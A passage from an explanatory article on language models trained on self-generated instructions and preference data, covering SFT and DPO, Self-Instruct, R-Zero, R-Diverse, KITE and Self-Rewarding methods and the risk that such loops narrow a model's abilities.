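# Language models trained on their own instructions and preference data, and the risk of narrow generalisation

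## How a language model trains on its own output

In a self-improvement loop, a language model produces some or all of the data for its next round of training. In the fullest version, the model writes questions, answers them and judges the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were judged good, and the loop repeats with the updated model. The approach is appealing largely because it costs less than having people write and grade examples, which they do slowly. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also point out that human graders may need a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty. The main doubt is whether the model improves broadly. Many loops generate their data from a few datasets, often of school mathematics, and a model can improve at that kind of problem while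 staying the same or getting worse at everything else.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and preferences

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Developers first pre-train the model, starting from random weights and training it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This stage takes the most computing power and produces a model that continues documents well but doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. Given a question, such a model may produce three more questions, because its training text includes worksheets that list questions one after another.

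Post-training covers everything that comes after. Its raw material is the instruction, meaning any question or request that the model should learn to answer. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer token by token. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), whose *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* surveys the methods, write the quantity that SFT maximises, averaged over all examples, as

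$$J_{\text{SFT}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y^t\mid x,\,y^{<t})$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the answer, $|y|$ its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after the instruction and the earlier tokens. Pre-training maximises the same kind of expression without an instruction. Every token counts equally, and nothing in the formula represents a bad answer.

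A preference pair consists of two answers to the same instruction, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on the pair raises the probability that the model gives the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Training data also differ in where the answers come from. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning because it picks the actions. Other answers come from a fixed dataset or another model. The survey by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and developers train it only on the attempts that reach the correct answer. The offline form samples all the attempts from the model as it was before this training, while the online form samples them from the model as it changes. With the online form, the model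 keeps improving in the later stages, when it is already very different from the model that training started with.

### One round of the loop

A round has three steps: generate, select, train. Suppose the loop starts from a few dozen human-written word problems. The model is shown some of them and writes a new one: "A library keeps 35 books on each of 4 shelves, lends out 48 and gets 15 back. How many books are on the shelves now?" The model then answers its own problem four times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. In three attempts, it computes 140 − 48 + 15 = 107. In the other, it subtracts the returned books instead of adding them and gets 77.

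Selection needs a verifier, something that decides whether an answer is good. If a person had written the problem, the verifier could be the known answer. The model wrote this one, so there is no answer key, and the loop has to use a weaker verifier, such as a vote among the four attempts or a judging model. Even a perfect key would miss some flawed reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled solutions by their final answers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. For example, an attempt at the library problem with the steps 140 − 48 = 82 and 82 + 15 = 107 would pass, because the two errors cancel.

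The training step can use the result in two ways. An SFT example contains the problem and one of the solutions that end in 107, and the loop discards the 77 solution. A preference pair contains the problem, a 107 solution marked as chosen and the 77 solution marked as rejected, so the mistake of subtracting returned books remains in the training data. The updated model then begins the next round.

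### Direct preference optimisation

The most common way of training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier practice took two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to score answers as human raters would, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score $r(x,y)$ without letting the language model drift too far:

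$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. The KL term measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

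DPO removes the reward model by algebra. For any reward, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ under this objective has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum that nobody can afford to compute. It depends only on the instruction, though. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The loss is then

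$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l))\big)\big]$$

with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected answer. Take the library pair. When training begins, the model equals its reference, $\Delta$ is zero for both answers, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that some updates later the log-probability of the 107 solution has risen by 3 and that of the 77 solution has fallen by 5. The difference between the two is then 8. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the input to $\sigma$ comes to 0.8 and the loss to 0.37, so there is still something to gain from pushing further. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the same shifts bring the loss down to 0.02 and the pair has almost no pull left. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. The gradient works the same way on each pair, with most weight on those that the model still ranks wrongly; when Rafailov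 and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

Two properties of the DPO formula matter for loops. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The formula also treats every label as correct. If three out of four attempts had given 77 and a vote had picked the winner, DPO would train the model towards 77 as strongly as towards a correct answer. Variants such as IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change the loss, but none of them detects wrong labels either.

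### Who supplies what

"Self-generated" is a loose term because a round of training draws on four inputs, each of which may come from a person, a stronger model or the model in training. The inputs are the instruction, the answer, the label (the verdict that an answer is good, or better than another) and the seed data (the small set of examples or topics from which a training loop starts). Methods that use a fixed set of instructions need no separate seed data.

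| Method | Instruction | Answer | Label | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | person | person | person | none |
| DPO on human preferences | person | model in training | person | none |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | person | model in training | person's answer key | none |
| The library example, labelled by vote | model in training | model in training | model in training | person |

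Self-Instruct, an early method, is known for having the model write the instructions, and Self-Rewarding Language Models is known for having the model label the answers. An exact description of any method states which inputs come from the model rather than from people, as in "self-generated answers to human instructions, labelled with a human answer key".

In their survey, Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish the source of the feedback from the source of the tasks. They count training against an answer key as human supervision of every example, even if a program does the comparing, because each new problem needs a new key. They also find that many methods in which a model trains its own judge keep human-written instructions, a human-designed judging format or an initial stage of supervised training. Removing people from an input introduces other errors, since agreement among samples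 can reinforce a shared mistake, and model-written tasks can be invalid or much too easy.

When a stronger model supplies the training data, the procedure is called distillation. In *TinyGSM* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a dataset of grade-school math problems with Python solutions, and training on it raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5 from 44.6% to 68.2% on the GSM8K test. The data came from a model with skill that Phi-1.5 lacked, which explains the large gain. A self-improvement loop has no such outside source, or only a partial one, as when a stronger model judges the outputs, so results from one setting cannot be assumed to hold in the other.

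Self-correction at answering time leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can reread and revise its draft, or produce many drafts and have a verifier pick one. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to recognise correct solutions and used it as the verifier. Choosing among 100 candidates helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Results got worse with more than 400 candidates per problem, which the researchers attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier happened to rate highly. The procedure becomes a loop only if developers train the model on the selected answers, and the model then also trains on any wrong answers the verifier selected.

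### GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, is one of two mathematics datasets that recur in this research, partly because a program can check their answers. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver has to work out how many each person gets, which is 6.

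*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes MATH, a harder dataset of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and 7,500 of them are for training. One problem is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. There are seven pairs: six of mixed colour and one of two yellows. The models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

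That forecast was soon out of date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard built on 500 of the problems, with 96.4% in January 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, a result also reported in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe GSM8K as easy for every leading model they tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the same 2.12% of questions, and flaws in the dataset may explain much of that, since the share fell to 0.76% when a program rewrote the problems. The high scores also do not seem to depend on memory of particular problems. Across 16 leading models, changing the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems left average accuracy unchanged, whereas the same treatment of a 2024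 competition, the AIME, cut it from 84.46% to 70.25%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. GSM8K and MATH are thus both saturated, but they can still measure progress in small models. Llama 3.1 8B, whose 8 billion parameters are typical of published loop experiments, scored 44.4% on the Vals AI leaderboard. A gain on GSM8K or MATH in such an experiment is real evidence about that model, but little evidence of whether the same loop would help a leading one.

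### How to read the scores

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Pass@N therefore shows how much the model is able to solve, while pass@1 shows how reliably it does so.

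Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the training set, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@100 peaked within the first few passes and then fell steeply. The model had become overconfident, and its attempts covered fewer of the possible solutions. Its output diversity, or how much its answers to one instruction differ, had shrunk, which pass@1 alone would not show.

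Majority voting takes the most common final answer among several attempts. It needs no answer key, so it can be used both to answer questions and to verify answers inside a training loop. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran models on very large numbers of variants of GSM8K problems and found that voting over more attempts filtered out random slips but not the mistakes that a model makes nearly every time. On one problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running at low reasoning effort, gave the same wrong answer, 2/7. A loop that labelled its data by majority vote would mark those wrong answers as correct and train on them.

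These measures can assess breadth only if the test problems differ from the training data. A task is out-of-domain if it is unlike the tasks from which the training data was developed, so the term is relative to a method. MATH is mildly out-of-domain for a loop that starts from GSM8K alone, but in-domain for a loop that starts from both. Programming, factual questions and open-ended writing are further out-of-domain. Fresh variants of GSM8K problems help detect memorised items but remain in-domain. Narrowing means that scores rise on the trained kind of task and stay flat or fall on out-of-domain tasks. To detect it, an experimenter has to test the model on both kinds of task before and after the loop.

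## Instructions a model writes for itself

A model needs some indication of what kind of new instructions to write, so most methods show it a few existing ones and let it continue the list. A model can easily produce thousands of instructions this way, but making them differ in ways that matter for training is much harder. The methods below vary mainly in how they attempt this.

### Self-Instruct

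Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, applied the idea to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that had been through pre-training only. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each consisting of an instruction and one worked example. These tasks formed a pool, which GPT-3 then enlarged by repeating four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
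2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning that only a few answers are possible.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and an output for the instruction. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to fit. In the opposite order, the inputs leaned towards one answer: for a task about spotting grammar errors, the model mostly wrote correct sentences.
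4. A filter drops any instruction that is too similar in wording to one already in the pool, along with those that mention pictures or graphs. The rest join the pool.

The filter measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which compares the length of the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, to the lengths of the texts. Scores run from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts, and the filter rejects a new instruction that scores 0.7 or higher against any instruction in the pool.

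After many rounds of generation, the procedure had produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The researchers then used SFT to train GPT-3 on them once. No step checked whether the answers were correct. One of the researchers inspected 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. The instruction, input and output were all valid in 54% of the examples.

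Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on the main test, 119 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks outside the training data. The benchmark uses ROUGE-L to compare a model's outputs with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8. Much of the gain reflects how low GPT-3 started. Before this training, it usually responded with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should. Examples with wrong answers can still teach a model to address the request and then stop, which may be why the errors did so little damage.

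The gains from adding more instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 when people graded the model's answers to 252 new instructions of the kind users might give. On Super-NaturalInstructions, they levelled off after a few hundred. Replacing the training outputs with ones from a stronger InstructGPT model improved the human-graded results by a further 10%, so better answers in the training data still helped. Wang, Kordi and colleagues expected most of the gains to be on tasks that are common in pre-training text, with less benefit for unusual ones.

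### New questions from ten GSM8K problems

The seeds for Self-Instruct covered many kinds of task. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) started from a much narrower set of ten questions from GSM8K. The researchers put several of these in random order in a prompt and let Google's PaLM-540B continue with new questions. The model then answered each new question 32 times. The researchers kept the questions on which the answers mostly agreed, and trained the model on every solution that reached the majority answer. They did the same with the real GSM8K training questions, again without using the answer key.

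| Questions used for training | GSM8K test, one answer | GSM8K test, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| written by PaLM from ten problems | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| GSM8K training set | 73.5% | 82.1% |

The self-written questions produced a little over half the single-answer gain that the real questions did. Since a majority vote supplied the labels in both cases, the difference must come from the questions' number, their variety or how well the model could answer them. The selection rule probably contributed, because a question on which 32 attempts agree is one the model can already handle. There is still good reason to keep such questions, since answers with more agreement were more often correct on GSM8K.

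Huang, Gu and colleagues tested the model trained from ten seeds only on GSM8K, so this experiment doesn't show whether the gain extends beyond that benchmark. For their out-of-domain test, they used a model trained on real questions from six datasets, covering arithmetic, reading, common sense and logical inference. That model's accuracy rose on all six unseen benchmarks, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on algebra problems and from 75.3% to 77.8% on questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning.

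### How seeds steer what a model writes

A model shown eight word problems about shopping and sharing will most likely write another on the same themes, with about the same length and difficulty, so seeds influence much more than the topic. If the new instructions also go back into the pool, whatever the model overproduces takes up a growing share of the examples in later prompts. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, call this bias amplification and warn that test scores may not reveal it immediately.

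Leaving out the seeds doesn't remove the bias, because the model then generates whatever its earlier training made most likely. Yu and colleagues generated 1,000 queries with seeds and 1,000 without, and measured the variety of each set with the Vendi score.

Friedman and Dieng introduced this measure in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many completely different items would be as varied as the collection at hand. To compute it for $n$ queries, a program turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning and fills an $n \times n$ table with the similarity of every pair. It then scales the table so that its diagonal sums to 1 and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which also sum to 1. The score is

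$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score for $n$ items is 1 if they are all identical and $n$ if they are all fully dissimilar. If four questions form two pairs, with identical questions within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

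Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 wrote 1,000 queries that scored 12.0, which means they were only as diverse as a dozen unrelated queries. The same number from GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2-0905 scored lower still. The 175 Self-Instruct seeds scored 20.0 on their own. Yu and colleagues then tried several ways of generating queries from this pool. Showing the model a few seeds at a time, as Self-Instruct does, kept diversity close to that of the pool, as did rewriting a single seed into new versions. Drawing on the pool as a whole dataset raised the score to 29.1.

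A model can thus write a set of queries more varied than its seeds if the method uses all of the seeds. The size of the increase is uncertain, because 1,000 queries can vary more than 175 seeds simply by being a larger set, and the score also depends on how the vectors represent meaning. The test didn't include training a model on the queries, so it doesn't show how much a higher Vendi score would help.

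### How a question writer comes to repeat itself

Repetition can get worse when training also updates the model that writes the questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model and no seed questions. One copy, the Challenger, writes problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them. A person still chooses the subject, since the Challenger is prompted to write a new competition problem from any field of mathematics.

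In each round, the Challenger trains first. The Solver answers each new problem ten times, and $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The Challenger's reward for the problem is

$$r=\max\Big(0,\;1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|-\frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree, which the researchers take as a sign that the problem is at the edge of the Solver's ability. The last term penalises repetition, where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $|C|$ is the number in the same cluster of similarly worded problems. The clustering uses BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words two texts share.

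The Challenger then writes 8,000 candidates, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and gets a reward for each answer that matches the majority. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, three rounds raised the average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. Without the repetition penalty, which is a simple check on wording, the average reached only 45.8.

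Huang, Yu and colleagues also found that every model they tried eventually got worse after its initial gains, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) continued to round five and reported that the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 to 42.9, about where it had started. The 8-billion-parameter model fell less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed well above its initial 49.2.

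Wrong labels are the most obvious explanation for the decline. As the problems get harder, the majority answer, which serves as the label, is wrong more often. In one check, with GPT-4o supplying the correct answers, label accuracy fell from 79% in round one to 63% in round three. Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation and suggest that a loss of diversity may be a more fundamental cause. In another check, with Gemini as the reference, the smallest model started to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until label accuracy was down to 48.8%. That rules out a single threshold for all models, but a larger model may simply tolerate more errors.

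The reward formula shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose that 32 of the 128 problems in a batch are near-copies of one problem on which the Solver's ten attempts split five to five. Each copy gets 1 for difficulty and loses 32/128 for repetition, for a reward of 0.75. A problem unlike any other in the batch, on which seven of the ten attempts agree, gets 0.6 for difficulty and loses less than 0.01. Training therefore favours the copies until they fill about 40% of the batch. The penalty also counts repetition only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to a type of problem from a previous round without being penalised.

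### Reworded questions that need the same skill

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false diversity. In the "local diversity illusion", the problems within a batch differ from each other but repeat those of earlier rounds. In the "surface diversity illusion", the problems differ in wording but require nearly the same reasoning. The surface illusion is harder to detect with a filter that compares wording.

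Three of the examples ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels side by side. One begins "Find the number of ways", another "How many ways can you" and the last "How many ways are there". The three share most of their words, although Li and colleagues present them as questions that a wording filter might let through. ROUGE-L is between 0.74 and 0.81 for each pair, so Self-Instruct's filter would have kept only one of them. R-Zero's clustering would also have grouped them if they had appeared in the same batch. But they came from different rounds, and R-Zero's penalty doesn't compare questions across rounds, which a better measure of similarity wouldn't fix.

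A pair of problems about painted houses is much harder to catch. In one, a small town has ten houses in a row, each of which can be red, blue or green, and neighbouring houses must differ. In the other, a mayor chooses from ten colours for 20 numbered houses, and consecutive houses must differ. ROUGE-L for this pair is only about 0.44, so both problems would pass Self-Instruct's filter, but the reasoning is identical. The first house can have any of $k$ colours and each of the other houses any colour except that of the house before it, which gives $k(k-1)^{n-1}$ ways to paint $n$ houses. The answers are 3 × 2⁹, or 1,536, and 10 × 9¹⁹. A model that can solve either problem has little to learn from the other. A threshold low enough to catch the pair would also remove many unrelated problems that share stock phrases such as "how many different ways".

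Wording filters therefore remove copies and light paraphrases, but they can't guarantee that the questions call for different skills. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which suggests increasing variety, but over the same rounds the share of new problems that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of their closest predecessors rose from 71% to 84%. Those percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count problems as duplicates if they used the same core method, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The increase is more informative, because GPT-4o applied the same strict standard throughout.

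### R-Diverse

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's two roles and its majority-vote labels, and changes how the Challenger's penalty works. To deal with repetition between rounds, it stores earlier problems in a memory and penalises new ones that resemble them. With $s_{\max}$ as a new problem's similarity to the closest stored problem and $s_{\text{mean}}$ as its average similarity to all of them, the added penalty is

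$$P=\tfrac12\,\max(0,\;s_{\max}-0.5)+\tfrac12\,\max(0,\;s_{\text{mean}}-0.25)$$

The first part discourages close copies of stored problems. The second discourages problems from an area where the memory already holds many, even if none of them is very similar to the new one. Stored problems also make up 30% of the Solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them.

To catch reworded problems, R-Diverse compares solution methods instead of texts. A small coding model translates each problem into a short Python function, replacing names such as "apples" or "speed" with neutral symbols. Another model turns the code into a vector, and the penalties use the similarity of these vectors. For instance, one problem describes a group of chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs and asks how many are rabbits. Its program solves $x+y=35$ and $2x+4y=94$. A problem about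 the wheels of cars and motorcycles leads to almost the same program, so R-Diverse penalises the two as near-duplicates.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in every round and averaged 52.6 after five, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.1. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5, compared with R-Zero's peak of 54.7. The share of problems that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Both remedies seem to help, the memory somewhat more than the comparison of solution methods. In the smaller model, removing the memory penalty and the replay together lowered the final average to 49.6, while removing the comparison lowered it to 50.5.

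These gaps of two or three points need some caution because the average includes small, volatile tests. On the 2025 AIME competition, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 in successive rounds. The rise from 2.2 to 16.0 alone moves the seven-test average by two points. Without replay, the average was 51.2, but the results don't fully separate the effects of repetition from those of bad labels. Replayed problems come from earlier rounds, when majority answers were more accurate, so replay may improve the labels as well as prevent forgetting.

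It is less clear how large the gains are outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Li and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.4 to 55.2. But Huang, Yu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 50.6, so R-Diverse may have improved the score by about 5 points rather than 18. R-Diverse's way of measuring variety is also hard to apply elsewhere, because a request for a short story or advice can't naturally be translated into a Python function.

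### Questions aimed at a model's weaknesses

Variety alone doesn't ensure that new questions cover what the model most needs to learn. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked within GSM8K. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its command of individual skills before and after. Some skills that were already strong, including handling data and money, improved, while some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling, got worse. This narrowing occurred within a single dataset and wouldn't show in an average score.

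The KITE method generates new questions that target a model's weak skills. A language model first tags each training question with the skills it requires. KITE then uses the right and wrong answers of the model being assessed to estimate the probability that it has mastered each skill. These estimates come from a statistical model used in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is 90% if the assessed model has all the required skills and 10% otherwise. The skills with low estimates go into the prompts for new questions.

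While the model writes these questions, KITE makes unlikely words more likely. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by that token's rank raised to the power of 0.75, then rescales the probabilities. Before rescaling, this multiplies the top-ranked token's probability by 1 and the sixteenth's by 8.

Each round produces 2,000 candidate questions and keeps 500. The model answers each candidate ten times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. KITE selects questions that score between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Below that range the model nearly always gives the same answer, and above it the question may be too far beyond the model's ability. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then checks the answers and corrects any that are wrong. KITE then retrains the original model on the human data and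 all the questions collected so far.

Luo and colleagues tested KITE on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows scores for two of them after five rounds, averaged over GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Training data | Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| none (initial model) | 71.10 | 43.45 |
| human data only | 71.92 | 44.55 |
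| human data and Self-Instruct questions | 71.45 | 43.90 |
| human data and KITE questions | 72.86 | 45.23 |

In all five models, adding Self-Instruct questions to the human data gave a lower average than the human data alone. In 2022, by contrast, the same approach raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. The newer models already follow instructions, so they no longer need to learn that basic skill from generic self-written questions. KITE did better than the human data in every model, but only by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The effect was clearest on GSM8K, and the researchers don't claim a significant improvement on GPQA.

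Targeting mattered more than the added randomness. Removing the diagnosis of weak skills lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untrained model, while removing the boost for unlikely tokens lowered it only to 44.9. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores kept rising for nine rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct also improved on two harder mathematics competitions not used in its training, which is evidence of transfer, though only within mathematics.

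Because gpt-5-mini supplied the verified answers, KITE's results don't show that a model can sustain such gains alone. Luo and colleagues point out that every synthetic-data method in the comparison had the same help, so the help alone can't explain KITE's lead. But KITE selects questions on which the model is unsure, where it can learn the most from a stronger model's answers. Part of KITE's advantage may therefore come from making better use of gpt-5-mini. If the labels came from majority vote instead, these questions would be among the most likely to get wrong answers.

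## Preference pairs a model builds for itself

For a mathematics problem, an answer key or a majority vote can supply the label in a preference pair. A request for advice or a short story has no final answer to check or count, so methods for general instructions need another source of labels. Some have the model grade its own answers. Others produce one answer in a way that should make it better than the other, or compute a score from the probabilities the model gives each answer.

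### Self-Rewarding: one model answers and grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single model in both roles. They trained Llama 2 70B, a pre-trained model from Meta, with SFT on two sets of data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people. The first set contained 3,200 instructions with highly ranked answers. The second contained 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score. A model had written these gradings, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

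Each round then has five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new instructions in the manner of Self-Instruct. It stays fixed throughout.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model grades every answer three times on a scale of up to five points, and a program averages the scores.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. If the scores are equal, the instruction drops out.
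5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

With the grading prompt, the model scores each answer by adding up points. An answer gets one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a clear, well-organised answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. Before any training on grading examples, the model ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with this additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with a prompt that described five levels of quality to choose from.

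The first of Yuan and colleagues' three iterations is supervised fine-tuning on human data, and the other two train the model on preference pairs it judged itself. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
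|---|---|---|---|
| after SFT | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| after one self-judged round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| after two self-judged rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, and in a small blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. But the answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the gain. The model's judging skill came mostly from people, since the grading examples had raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% and the two rounds added only three points. When the researchers left these examples out, the model's scores clustered at 4, and the first round produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964.

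The rejected answers were also necessary. When the researchers left them out and added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the SFT data, the resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

Little of the improvement carried over to mathematics or reasoning. Over the two self-judged rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Open Assistant seeds contained too few reasoning tasks. Training that starts from conversational data can therefore narrow a model's abilities, as can training that starts from mathematics problems.

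### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Self-Rewarding trains the model on pairs of answers, so any improvement in its grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model on pairs of judgements. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the grading examples from Self-Rewarding. In each of four rounds, the model then wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 instructions and graded every answer 11 times.

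To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers changed how a program selects the pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for an instruction, and $\rho$ a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores no more than $(1-\rho)\,S_{\min}+\rho\,S_{\max}$. Suppose that the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4. A short answer with a score of 4.3 then passes the threshold of 4.2 and wins over a long one with a perfect 5.

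The pairs of judgements come from a further procedure:

1. For each instruction, a program picks the answer whose 11 scores vary the most.
2. The model, now acting as a "meta-judge", compares the judgements of that answer two at a time and decides which applies the grading rules more accurately. It makes each comparison in both orders.
3. The program converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and gives less weight to wins in the position that the meta-judge favours.
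4. The judgement with the highest rating becomes the chosen one and that with the lowest the rejected one. A filter removes pairs in which the chosen judgement is too long.

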